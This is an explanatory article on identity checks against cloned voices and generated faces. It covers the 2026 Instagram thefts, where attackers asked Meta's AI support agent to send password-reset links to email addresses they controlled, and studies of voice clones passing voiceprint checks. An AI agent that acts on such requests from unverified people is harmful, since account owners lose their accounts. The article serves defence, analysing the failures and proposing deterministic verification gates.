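# Identity verification when attackers can clone voices and generate faces and documents

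## What does a remote identity check do, and where does it sit around an AI support agent?

Remote identity verification means checking, by phone or online, that a person is who they claim to be. Banks do it when someone opens an account online, and mobile operators do it when a caller asks to move a number to a new SIM card. The company asks for something a stranger should not be able to supply, such as a voice that matches a stored voiceprint, a selfie that matches a photo on file, or a picture of a passport or driving licence. Software can judge all of these without human review.

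Two developments have put pressure on these checks. Companies have begun to move customer support from human staff to AI support agents, which are language models that talk to customers and can act on their accounts, for example by sending a password reset. Generative models have also become good at imitating particular people. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce new speech in their voice. A deepfake is generated or altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

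### A lost phone, step by step

Suppose a customer loses the phone that held her saved passwords and login codes. She opens the company's help page on a borrowed laptop and types that she is locked out. An AI support agent asks which account is hers and what happened, and concludes that she needs a password reset. Because anyone could name an account, the agent passes her to a separate check, which asks her to photograph her driving licence and record a short video of her face. Software decides whether the licence is genuine and whether the face belongs to its owner, then returns a pass, a fail or a referral to a human. If she passes, the agent calls a tool that sends a reset link, and she regains the account by choosing a new password. An impostor who passed the check could take over the account in the same way.

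Parts of this are already in ordinary use. The assistant described on Meta's *Customer support* page can reset passwords and offers to "take action for you directly". Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes an optional selfie video added to the recovery process, which also recognizes the user's usual device and locations.

The important design choice is which component controls access to the account. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark that tests voice agents on a simulated utility billing line, has a sensible design. The agent collects the account number, the full name and one further detail, such as a postal code or the amount of the last bill, and passes them to a verification tool. The tool returns whether the details match without revealing which one was wrong, and three failures block further attempts. No account tool runs until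 the check succeeds. After that, the tools act on the verified account, whatever account number the language model supplies. A caller who persuades the model that she is the customer still cannot get into the account without passing the check.

Many systems lack that separation. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents in conversations shared by several people. The tool frameworks accepted whichever requester the agent named and did not verify the speaker. Depending on the agent, between 22% and 72% of the episodes with tools included an action taken under the wrong person's name or one the speaker had no authority to request. These rates do not carry over to support lines, which are a different setting, but a support agent with the same design would have the same flaw. Moving the decision out of the model also has a drawback, because the account's safety then depends entirely on the check.

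### Why recovery is the hard case

A company may check identity at sign-up, at login or in account recovery, and it has very different evidence to work with each time.

At sign-up, the company has no earlier record of the applicant, but it can ask for a lot of evidence. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for such checks, divide the work into resolution (establishing who the applicant is supposed to be), validation (checking that the evidence is authentic and accurate) and verification (checking that the evidence belongs to the applicant). The company then opens the account and ties authenticators to it, such as a password, a code-generating app or a security key.

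Login is much simpler because nobody needs to establish again who the person is. NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator already tied to the account.

Account recovery begins when that proof is missing. NIST uses the term only for people who have lost control of the authenticators they need; someone who has forgotten a password but can still log in another way is just replacing a password. NIST recognises four general methods of recovery: the customer can present a recovery code saved earlier, receive a code at an address already on file, receive one through a trusted contact, or repeat part of the original identity check. All but the last depend on something the customer arranged in advance and still has. People can lose those things too, and IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, notes that a Reddit user who has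 lost the password, the devices and the backup codes loses the account for good.

Most companies would rather not do that to a paying customer. The alternative is to accept weaker evidence. If the customer can no longer use anything set up earlier to prove who they are, the company must rely mostly on how they look and sound and what documents they can show. Companies have a commercial incentive to let people in. Meta reported that during 2025, attempts to recover hacked accounts in the US and Canada became over 30% more likely to succeed, but that figure measures how often owners regained access and doesn't show how many impostors were kept out.

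A strong login does little to protect an account if an attacker can bypass it through account recovery by falsely claiming to have lost a phone. The Instagram account thefts of 2026 went through recovery.

Identity checks are also harder when the account holder never proved an identity at sign-up. A bank that copied a passport at sign-up can compare a new selfie with the passport photo, but a social network may have only the pictures its user has posted, which an attacker can often see as well. For accounts without a proven identity, NIST does not allow recovery through a repeated identity check and requires a recovery code or a recovery contact instead. NIST writes for government systems, however, and a private company can decide otherwise. NIST also requires that the account holder be notified after every recovery, which is a good rule but helps only if the owner sees the message in time.

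### Scores and thresholds

Remote identity checks rely mainly on four automated judgements. Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored voiceprint to decide whether both come from the same person. Face comparison does the same for a selfie and a reference photo, often the portrait on an identity document. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a photo, a screen, a mask or a generated video. Document validation uses images to decide whether an identity document is genuine, for instance by checking that the machine-readable lines match the printed data.

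Each check turns an input into a number. In speaker verification, a neural network converts each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network is trained to place embeddings of the same person's voice close together and those of different people's voices far apart. The score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is commonly their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is near 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The software accepts the caller if the score reaches a preset threshold.

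The choice of threshold trades one error for another. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors or forgeries that a check lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine people or documents that it turns away. Take an invented voice check with scores from 0 to 100, tried on 1,000 genuine customers and 1,000 impostors:

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Genuine customers rejected |
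|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 (8%) | 10 (1%) |
| 60 | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| 70 | 5 (0.5%) | 120 (12%) |

Every row describes the same check. At a threshold of 60, both error rates are 3%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system in one number.

It is a poor guide to what happens in use, however. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, an account of the latest in a series of public contests for detecting fake speech, give two reasons for dropping it as their main measure: a real system must fix its threshold in advance, and its two errors do not cost the same. For the detection task they score entries instead by a weighted sum,

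cost = β × (false rejection rate) + (false acceptance rate),

where β reflects how common fakes are and how much each error hurts. Their β is about 1.9, so turning away genuine speech counts nearly twice as much as accepting a fake. With that weight the threshold of 60 is the best in the table (a cost of 8.7, in percentage points, against 9.9 and 23.3). A company that feared theft far more, and counted each point of false acceptance as heavily as twenty points of false rejection, would choose 70 and annoy 12% of its customers. Nothing in an equal error rate of 3% tells a reader which of these companies they are dealing with.

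NIST allows software that compares a face or voice with a claimed identity to wrongly match at most 1 person in 10,000 and wrongly reject at most 1 in 100. Its limits are much looser for document validation, where a product may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

### Is it the same person, and is it genuine?

In an ordinary matching test, the impostors are other people offering their own faces or voices, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how often two strangers happen to resemble each other. It does not cover an attacker who presents a copy of the customer's face or voice.

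Wang and colleagues test voice login systems on three kinds of recordings: real speech from the right person, real speech from somebody else, and spoofed speech. Matching checks whether the speaker is the right person, while an anti-spoofing detector is a model that decides whether a recording or image is genuine, whoever it shows. A secure system has to do both and accept only real speech from the right person. For faces, the liveness check does much of the anti-spoofing.

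A good voice clone is built to pass the matching half of the check. Developers of voice-cloning models evaluate them with the same kind of network that performs speaker verification. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), for example, reports the highest similarity scores on three verification networks as its main success. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) went further and made the similarity score part of the reward in the model's final training.

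In that last project, the clones averaged 81.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real speaker across 55 sets of recordings in many languages, while genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. The clones were well ahead on clean read speech (83.4 against 70.7), but the real people kept a narrow lead on recordings from uncontrolled settings (79.3 against 77.3). These results may flatter the clones a little, because Clark and colleagues used the same network to provide the reward in the final training and to grade the results, and a different verifier might score the clones lower. But the clones already averaged 79.8 before that training. If scores in a voiceprint system are anything like these averages, raising the threshold won't solve the problem, because it would shut out a great many customers before it was strict enough to stop the clones.

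The check therefore depends mainly on its anti-spoofing half. For remote checks, NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostors' spoofing attempts succeed. That limit is 700 times the 0.01% it permits for false matches due to chance resemblance. The two limits come from different tests, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the industry controls chance resemblance much better than spoofing.

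In late 2026, a voice sample and the technology to clone it are both easy to get. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes models that anyone may download, which clone a voice from three seconds of speech and start producing sound in about a tenth of a second. Most voicemail greetings are longer than three seconds. The system Clark and colleagues published in November runs in real time on a phone, and both systems are fast enough for a live call.

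Faking a face takes about as little source material. *FiCA* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns one casual portrait into a photorealistic 3D head in about five seconds, and the head can then take on any expression in real time. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) generates live video of a talking and listening face from a single image and a stream of speech, on consumer graphics cards. Both are research systems for avatars, and the tools fraudsters might use vary more in quality. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were imperfect, but some could already produce convincing impersonations in real time.

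### In front of the camera or behind it

An attacker can get a fake into the check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker presents the fake to a real camera or microphone, using a printed photo, a mask, a screen playing a video, or a loudspeaker next to a phone. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds fake media into the software in place of what the camera or microphone captures.

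The distinction matters because many liveness checks look for traces of the first route, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen, and injected video has neither. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person pictured on a stolen driving licence. The licence is real, so it should pass document validation. The face should match as well, since the licence portrait can serve as the model for the fake. That leaves detecting the fake video as the only way to stop the attack. NIST says that a biometric comparison "does not prevent these attacks", and considers liveness checks and live capture of documents a partial defence, because the injected media must still get past them.

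It therefore also requires companies to look for signs that the picture did not come from a real sensor, such as a virtual camera or a tampered phone, and to examine the media for traces of forgery. It recommends, but does not require, that the device or its camera authenticate itself cryptographically. (Passkeys and chip-read documents apply cryptography to the credential instead.) Most of these checks are unavailable on an ordinary phone call, because the company receives a stream of sound and cannot inspect the phone at the other end.

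Attackers use these techniques less than demonstrations might suggest. Persona (2026), a company that sells selfie checks, analysed more than 27 million fraudulent selfies and found that the vast majority were fairly simple presentation attacks. Nearly one in four contained AI-generated content, and even among injection attacks, videos of real people were more common than generated faces. The count includes only detected fraud, so the best fakes are probably missing from it. Persona's staff add that high-quality generated selfies tend to appear when the target is valuable.

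## What went wrong when Meta's AI support agent handled account recovery?

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support agent to send password resets to email addresses they controlled. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, is the fullest official account. The tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, helps people who are locked out of Instagram, including by emailing them reset links. The system should have rejected requests that gave an address unconnected to the account, but it sent the link anyway. Whoever opened the link could choose a new password and log in as the owner, unless the account had two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code from a phone).

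404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report, described a video in which an attacker asks the agent to link a new email address to somebody else's account. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot*, reported that in such an exchange the agent emailed a code to the new address, the attacker typed it into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appeared. His outlet, TechCrunch, confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code.

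That code proved only that the attacker could read a mailbox the attacker had just named. NIST's recovery methods include sending a code to an address already on file, which would have reached the owner.

The attackers also used a VPN to appear near the account holder's home, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Meta had presented familiar locations as one of the signals that made recovery safer, but VPN users can choose where they appear to be. In March, Meta had promoted its AI as able to stop takeovers by noticing a login from a new place followed by a password change, as Koebler (2026) noted in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"*.

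### Six weeks and 20,225 accounts

Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users and dated 12 June, places the thefts between 17 April and 31 May. Hackers seem to have known the method earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had discussed it since March, when Meta announced that it had begun offering the assistant to some locked-out users. Meta says it discovered the incident on 31 May, the same day word spread across several Telegram channels, so the company may have noticed only once the method was public.

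The usual victim count, 20,225, comes from the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* and is probably too high. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had likely entered. It called the state's 37 cases an upper bound because some of those people may have recovered their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the total. An early report, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrongly presented the figure as a minimum, "at least" 20,225.

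It is unclear whether the total is worldwide. The number on the Maine form is supposed to include everyone affected, but Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats it as a count of Americans. Nebraska had 37 cases and Maine had 30, and the two states together hold about 1% of the US population. At that rate the whole country would have had roughly 6,700 cases, a third of the total. Two small states are a limited sample, and owners of coveted usernames may be concentrated in other states, but a gap that wide suggests that the total includes many people abroad.

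Some of the thieves wanted short usernames, which collectors buy, and others wanted attention. Hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant with pro-Iranian images. Meta confirmed that hackers had taken the White House account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

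### What Meta did about it

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the thefts, and that it cancelled the reset links the faulty code had produced. It also put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint, so nobody could get in without authenticating again. It promised to fix the missing address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. A week later it told users it had fixed the bug.

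Some users doubted that the first repair had worked. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the issue resolved on 1 June, but more people reported losing their accounts the next day. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* repeated a Telegram channel's claim that Meta had only removed the help button and that scripts could still reach the interface behind it. No outlet seems to have confirmed this, and it conflicts with Meta's statement that it took the vulnerable code out of production. The clean-up may have caused some of the alarm, since Stone said that owners might receive reset notices or security questions.

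Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch by early December 2026. An undated Meta product page still lists password resets and help regaining access among the assistant's functions, but the page may be older than the shutdown. Class Action U, a website that recruits claimants, was looking for victims after the breach, but no lawsuit over the thefts seems to have followed.

### Did two-factor authentication hold?

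Meta and the attackers agree that two-factor authentication stopped the takeovers. Meta wrote that the new password let a thief in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video said their method failed on every account that had it. Their statement is some evidence, because people who advertise a method have reason to exaggerate its reach.

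Other reports contradict this. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication "entirely". The security researcher Rachel Tobac also described a bypass in a post on X that Backlist reproduced. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a bypass. The agent would start a reset on a protected account without asking for the second factor, but the login that followed still required it. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to make this distinction.

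Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, said that attackers took a secondary account with a four-letter username even though it had two-factor authentication. This happened after Meta had announced the fix, and the attackers may have used another method, since several were rumoured to be circulating that week. Meta's count of 20,225 accounts cannot show whether attackers also used the support agent to take accounts with two-factor authentication, because it excludes them.

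Apart from Wong's case, the evidence suggests that a second factor stopped this attack. It would no longer protect accounts if a support agent could also turn it off for a caller who claimed to have lost their phone.

### Did generated selfies fool the face check?

Several outlets also reported that when the recovery process required a selfie video, the attackers generated one from the victim's public Instagram photos, and it passed. If this happened on any scale, it would be an important real-world failure of a face check.

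The claim that attackers used generated video to pass face checks seems to go back to a single blog. The Decoder credits it to The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), which was posted on 1 June and revised until 7 June, so the original wording is uncertain. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* repeated the claim on 1 June without naming a source. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) kept the word "apparently". OffSeq's *Instagram users locked out after Meta AI abused to steal accounts*, a machine-written summary of another outlet's article, included no such caution. It presented generated video as the main way in, although the blog's claim covered only cases in which a face check appeared.

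This repetition adds no evidence. TechCrunch was able to check a mailbox, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the selfie step, or a recording of it. The blog's chronology is also questionable, because it dates Meta's emergency fix to late on Friday, 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the thefts.

Meta's letter does not mention selfies or deepfakes. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since a legal notice about one bug need not describe every trick that thieves tried. A stronger reason to doubt it is that most thieves did not need a deepfake. In the process Meta describes, the reset link went to a stranger's address without any face check, and the reported videos don't show a face check either.

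The claim is still plausible. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains that its software compares a recovery selfie with photos on the user's own profile, so a good fake built from a public profile ought to match. Whether it would also pass as live video depends on the liveness check. The 20,225 accounts are not yet evidence that face checks failed.

### A bug or a gullible agent?

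Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a separate code path" that failed to compare the address the requester gave with the one on the account. Many reporters and researchers blame the agent instead. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff. The CyberSec Guru called the attack a prompt injection, text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its own.

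If Meta is right, the language model had little to do with the failure. A web form that lacked the same comparison would have sent out the same links, and adding the comparison solves the problem. If the critics are right, the model made a decision it should have refused to make, and another attacker may persuade it to do something else it should refuse.

The public evidence supports Meta on this narrow point. The message in the video was an ordinary request with no disguised command, so "prompt injection" is a poor name for what happened. A genuine customer who had lost access to an old mailbox might write much the same thing, and no model could tell the two requests apart from the text alone. Outsiders cannot fully check Meta's explanation because the company has not published its code or logs.

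But "functioned as intended" means that Meta intended a conversation with a stranger to be able to start a password reset. Meta relied on a comparison elsewhere in the system to make that safe, and that comparison was missing. A more suspicious model might have refused some of the thieves, along with some of the customers, but it would not have replaced the comparison.

### The confused deputy

The Decoder and The CyberSec Guru both connect the thefts to an older problem in computer security, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and uses it for them without checking whether they are entitled to the result. In the standard example, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to its owner's billing file, but ordinary users do not. When a user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing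 file's name, the compiler uses its own permission to overwrite the bills, so the user destroys them without breaking into anything.

An Instagram user cannot reset a stranger's password, but the support agent could start a reset on a stranger's account. The recovery system receives the agent's request as a call from a trusted internal program, and it is easy to forget that an unknown person prompted it. The CyberSec Guru considers this a common blind spot. Engineers who build the internal interface may treat the AI as an authorised caller and assume that someone else is responsible for preventing manipulation of the model.

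This description fits whether the model should have withheld the request or the code behind it should have rejected it. Either way, the system used its authority on behalf of someone who had not proved that they owned the account.

Replacing the AI agent with people would not remove the risk, because people can also be tricked or bribed into misusing their access. The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller first, and many would have. But the same article mentions thieves who bribed telecom insiders to move phone numbers to new SIM cards, and Goldin's comparison begins with human employees who fall for a good story.

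### Tying the check to the action

A more reliable remedy is to let ordinary code decide whether the reset happens, on the basis of what the requester has proved. The CyberSec Guru asks for "a hard deterministic gate, not an LLM judgment call" before any change to login data. For password resets, such a gate could enforce this rule:

*Send a reset for account A to address E only if E was on file for A before the conversation began, or if the requester has passed an identity check for A that authorises this reset.*

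The words "before the conversation began" matter because the attacker may have added a new address during the conversation. Meta describes a reset link sent to an unknown address, but in the videos, as reporters describe them, the attacker first asks the agent to link the new address to the account. If an agent can do that freely, limiting resets to addresses on file doesn't stop the attacker, whose address will be on file by then. The gate therefore also has to cover changes to contact details.

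The check must also belong to account A. Otherwise a thief could pass under their own name and then ask for access to somebody else's account. The tools in *VAmoS Part Deux* prevent this by acting only on the verified account. Limiting the check to one reset prevents anyone from getting into the account today by reusing a check the customer passed last week, perhaps to ask about a bill.

The recovery system should receive the result of an identity check directly from the checking service, or in a signed message that the agent can carry but not alter. If it relies on the agent's record instead, a caller whose selfie fails the face check could plead with the agent until it records the identity as verified, and the recovery system would accept that record.

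Two-factor authentication protected Instagram accounts even after an attacker had used the agent to set a new password. The login system still required the second factor, and the attacker could not remove that requirement through the chat.

The CyberSec Guru also recommends limiting how many resets an agent can start and setting alerts for unusual activity. These measures would not have protected the first victims, but they might have shortened the six weeks, because a fairly simple monitor could detect thousands of resets going to addresses new to those accounts.

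A strict rule makes recovery harder for the people the tool was meant to help. The first half of the rule works well for customers who can still read their old email. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to a device already on the account, which works well for customers who still have that device. Someone who has lost both the mailbox and the phone can get in only by passing an identity check, and so can an attacker whose fake passes it.

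## Can a cloned voice pass a voiceprint check?

A customer who has lost access to both their phone and their mailbox can still call from a borrowed phone. Many banks and tax authorities accept a caller's voice as proof of identity if it matches the customer's stored voiceprint. Whether this is safe depends on how closely a cloned voice matches that voiceprint.

### From speech to a score

To enrol callers in its voiceprint system, the UK tax authority, HMRC, asks them to repeat the phrase "my voice is my password" up to five times, according to its *Voice Identification Privacy Notice*. Other systems need no set phrase. The American bank Chase, for example, builds the voiceprint while a customer talks to its staff about something else, according to *Security as unique as your voice*. Both systems store the voice as an embedding, a list of numbers.

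On a later call, the caller claims an identity, usually by giving an account or reference number. The software then calculates the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the stored one. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Real embeddings are long, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the stored voiceprint is (2, 1, 2) and the threshold is 0.5. On a later call the customer's speech gives (2, −1, 2), so the similarity is (2×2 + 1×(−1) + 2×2) / (3×3) = 7/9, or 0.78. The same calculation for two other invented callers gives:

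| Caller | Embedding | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | (2, −1, 2) | 0.78 | accept |
| A stranger | (2, 1, −2) | 0.11 | reject |
| A clone of the customer | (6, −3, 2) | 0.62 | accept |

The clone is a worse match than the customer, but it only has to reach 0.5.

Developers set the threshold by comparing many recordings with other people's voiceprints and choosing a value above nearly all of the resulting scores. A threshold set this way could reject 99.99% of strangers and still accept nearly all clones, because a clone's score depends on how well the software copied the customer's voice. Better cloning software raises clones' scores without changing strangers' scores.

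HMRC's monitoring seems to have this gap. It works out a false positive rate by comparing each caller with a generic voice built from its customers' data. That rate can show how often ordinary voices match by chance, but not how often a cloned voice would match.

### Clones against a verifier

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cloned voices against a voiceprint verifier in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. Two of the systems turn text into speech, and the third converts one person's speech into another person's voice. Each system produced 20 minutes of fake speech per speaker, for a total of 50 hours across all three. They set the verifier's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%,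 the same as NIST's limit for chance matches.

| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech, stronger | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Text-to-speech, weaker | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even the least successful system got through more than 4,000 times as often as the threshold allows for strangers.

A stricter threshold would not help much either. Hong and colleagues report that two genuine recordings of the same person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. The averages in the table suggest that their threshold was just below that range, between 0.56 and 0.60, because clones averaging 0.598 passed slightly more than half the time and clones averaging 0.558 passed slightly less than half the time. To reject even half of the strongest system's clones, they would need a threshold of about 0.68, near the middle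 of the range for genuine customers. This estimate assumes that scores are spread fairly evenly around their averages.

Hong and colleagues claim more in their abstract than their experiment supports. They describe clones bypassing "commercial speaker verification systems", but they tested a research model, a published design called ECAPA-TDNN that they trained on VoxCeleb, a public collection of over a million recordings. The 82.7% was therefore not measured on any bank's product, which may be trained on telephone calls and may include an anti-spoofing detector. They also call the voice samples "very small", but twenty minutes of speech is easy to find for a podcaster or a politician and much harder to find for most bank customers. The newest cloning models need only seconds of speech, but Hong and colleagues did not test those.

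In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues attacked Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the voice login of the messaging app WeChat, and Amazon's Alexa, using only public cloning software and less than five minutes of speech from each target. Within a handful of attempts, they could get cloned voices accepted for 60% of the speakers. Cloning software has improved since then, though the companies may have improved their products too.

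Hong and colleagues count the clips that passed, while Wenger and colleagues count the people whose cloned voice passed at least once in several tries, which is closer to what an account holder cares about. If each attempt had an independent 43.1% chance, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because a clone that sounds wrong once will probably sound wrong again. Limiting attempts is still an easy defence. WeChat's limit was fairly high, at six voice logins a day before it required a password.

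Human listeners are a low standard for judging software that checks voices. In a survey of 200 people by Wenger and colleagues, listeners told a synthetic voice from the real speaker about half the time when they did not know the voice, and nearly 80% of the time when they did. Support staff seldom know their callers. Some companies argue that software can detect differences in speech that people cannot hear. *AI Voice Cloning*, by the brokerage Schwab, reassures customers that the company's tools "aren't so easily fooled" as the human ear because they analyse discrete features of speech. Only a detector that looks for signs of generated speech, not a verifier alone, could justify that confidence.

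### Adding a detector

Hong and colleagues also built a detector of that kind. It combines XLS-R, a network that learned general features of speech from 436,000 hours of recordings in many languages, with AASIST, a classifier designed to detect spoofing. They trained it on real and cloned speech from 30 of the Mandarin speakers and tested it on different speakers. Its equal error rate was 0.83%, compared with 12.43% for an older method. But the test fakes came from the same three cloning systems as the training fakes.

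The next test used speech from eight other systems, most of them closed products or models available only as demonstrations. It had 326 clips, 157 real and 169 synthetic. The equal error rate rose to 24.84%, which means accepting about 42 of the fakes and rejecting about 39 of the genuine clips. A bank would soon stop using a detector that rejected a quarter of its genuine callers.

Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 31%, and about 20 fakes per system are too few to rank the eight systems. But even 18% is more than twenty times the original error, so chance does not explain the rise. A more serious doubt is whether the new generators caused all of it. If the real clips also came from unfamiliar sources, the unfamiliar recordings may have caused some of the detector's errors.

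Another of their results makes this less likely to be the main cause. Without retraining, the detector had an equal error rate of 3.48% on one English test set and 4.59% on another, even though both the language and the recordings were new to it. Those sets date from 2021, however, and their fakes may be easier to catch. After listening to the failures, Hong and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned narrow traces left by one kind of speech generator, and that newer systems with natural rhythm and breathing do not leave them. The results fit that explanation, but listening cannot prove it. The ASVspoof 5 contest examines the same weakness on a much larger scale.

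Background noise also made the detector less accurate, but training on noisy speech largely fixed the problem. When the researchers added noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, the detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. After they included noise in the training data, the rate fell to 2.55% on noisy speech and 0.53% on clean speech. Developers can simulate street noise in advance, but they can't train on a generator that does not exist yet, and a bank has to cope with noise and new generators at once. ABA Banking Journal (2026), the American banking industry's magazine, describes the practical question for many banks as how well they can tell genuine callers from generated ones "under everyday phone conditions", which the 0.83% result on clean audio does little to answer.

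### Reporters who called their own accounts

In February 2023, Vice journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds, a large British bank, by phone. According to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*, Cox needed five minutes of recorded speech and a free online service, and could then hear his balances and recent transactions and transfers.

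A Guardian Australia reporter repeated the experiment the next month with a clone made from four minutes of speech and got into his own account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service. The clone worked even though Services Australia, the agency behind Centrelink, had claimed on its website that its voice system included liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reported that 3.8 million people had used voiceprints for Centrelink and over 7.1 million for the tax office.

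The caller also needed a customer reference number, but YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* pointed out that a thief might find one in discarded mail. Hank Jongen of Services Australia replied that voice recognition was "highly secure" and that the agency applied extra tests when it noticed something unusual. A Wall Street Journal reporter also got past a bank's voice check that year, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*.

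Unlike Hong and colleagues' experiment, these tests show that a cloned voice could pass voiceprint checks on systems the public was using. They don't show how often this works, because a reporter whose clone failed would have had much less reason to publish. The reporters also had advantages over an attacker, since they could record themselves as clearly as they liked and already knew their own account details.

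### Who still accepts a voiceprint

Lloyds Bank still offers the service that Cox got through. Its *Voice ID* page tells customers to say "My voice is my password", and says that because a voice is unique, nobody else can use the service on their behalf. Lloyds may well have improved the software since 2023, but no voiceprint system can justify that claim. Every customer also says the same phrase, so an attacker knows in advance what the clone has to say.

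Halifax, a brand in the same banking group, offers the same service. According to Halifax's *Voice ID*, customers can use the automated phone line to transfer money, change their security number or order a replacement card or PIN. Halifax does not specify which of these need more than a voice match. This matters because a caller who can replace a PIN with a voice alone can get through account recovery.

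Halifax does not offer voice recognition to everyone. In November 2025 it refused one customer without explaining why, and he complained. The Financial Ombudsman Service sided with the bank in a 2026 decision, *DRN-6253088*. The ombudsman said that voice recognition is "not suitable or effective for every customer" and that security is mainly a matter for the bank's commercial judgment.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, has been expanding its use of voiceprints. Its *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) scheduled the rollout to start with income tax calls in July 2025 and reach the National Insurance line in November. Callers who enrol no longer answer security questions at the start of a call. HMRC's undated *Debt Management and Banking Manual*, written for staff, states that callers whose voices match pass security automatically. In February 2025, two years after the reporters' tests, HMRC told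 the public that voiceprints "cannot be replicated or stolen".

The American investment firm Fidelity similarly promises that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere". This may be true of the stored file, which is encrypted and works only with Fidelity's system, but an attacker doesn't need the file. A recording of the customer talking is enough to clone their voice, and the customer may have posted one online.

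Other public bodies have kept using voiceprints. The Australian Taxation Office still offers them as an option, and its *Privacy notice* (2026) says that callers without one must answer questions every time. Services Australia remains on the list of voiceprint users kept by Australian Government Architecture, a catalogue of government technology, and its enrolled callers need neither a PIN nor security questions. New Zealand's tax authority, Inland Revenue, requires a voiceprint for some self-service options, according to its *Verifying your identity*. The country's public accident insurer, ACC, verifies callers by voice on its claims line, according to its *Voice verification and your privacy*.

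American financial firms also use voice checks. Chase offers them to most customers and plans to extend them to more products. PLANADVISER, a trade publication on retirement plans, lists TIAA, Transamerica and Empower among the firms that use voice-based tools. Chase may also ask security questions, depending on the request, and Schwab says it may still ask for a PIN for higher-risk transactions. Schwab's page has a 2014 copyright notice, so its rules may have changed.

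Announcements of a bank giving up voiceprints are hard to find. Banks may have dropped them quietly, since few would want to admit that an old check was weak. The clearest withdrawal is by a supplier, Amazon, which stopped taking new customers for its call-centre voiceprint service in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. This is weak evidence against voiceprints in general, because Amazon pointed its customers to another voice security company, and a consultant quoted in the article blamed the failure on Amazon's lack of expertise and investment.

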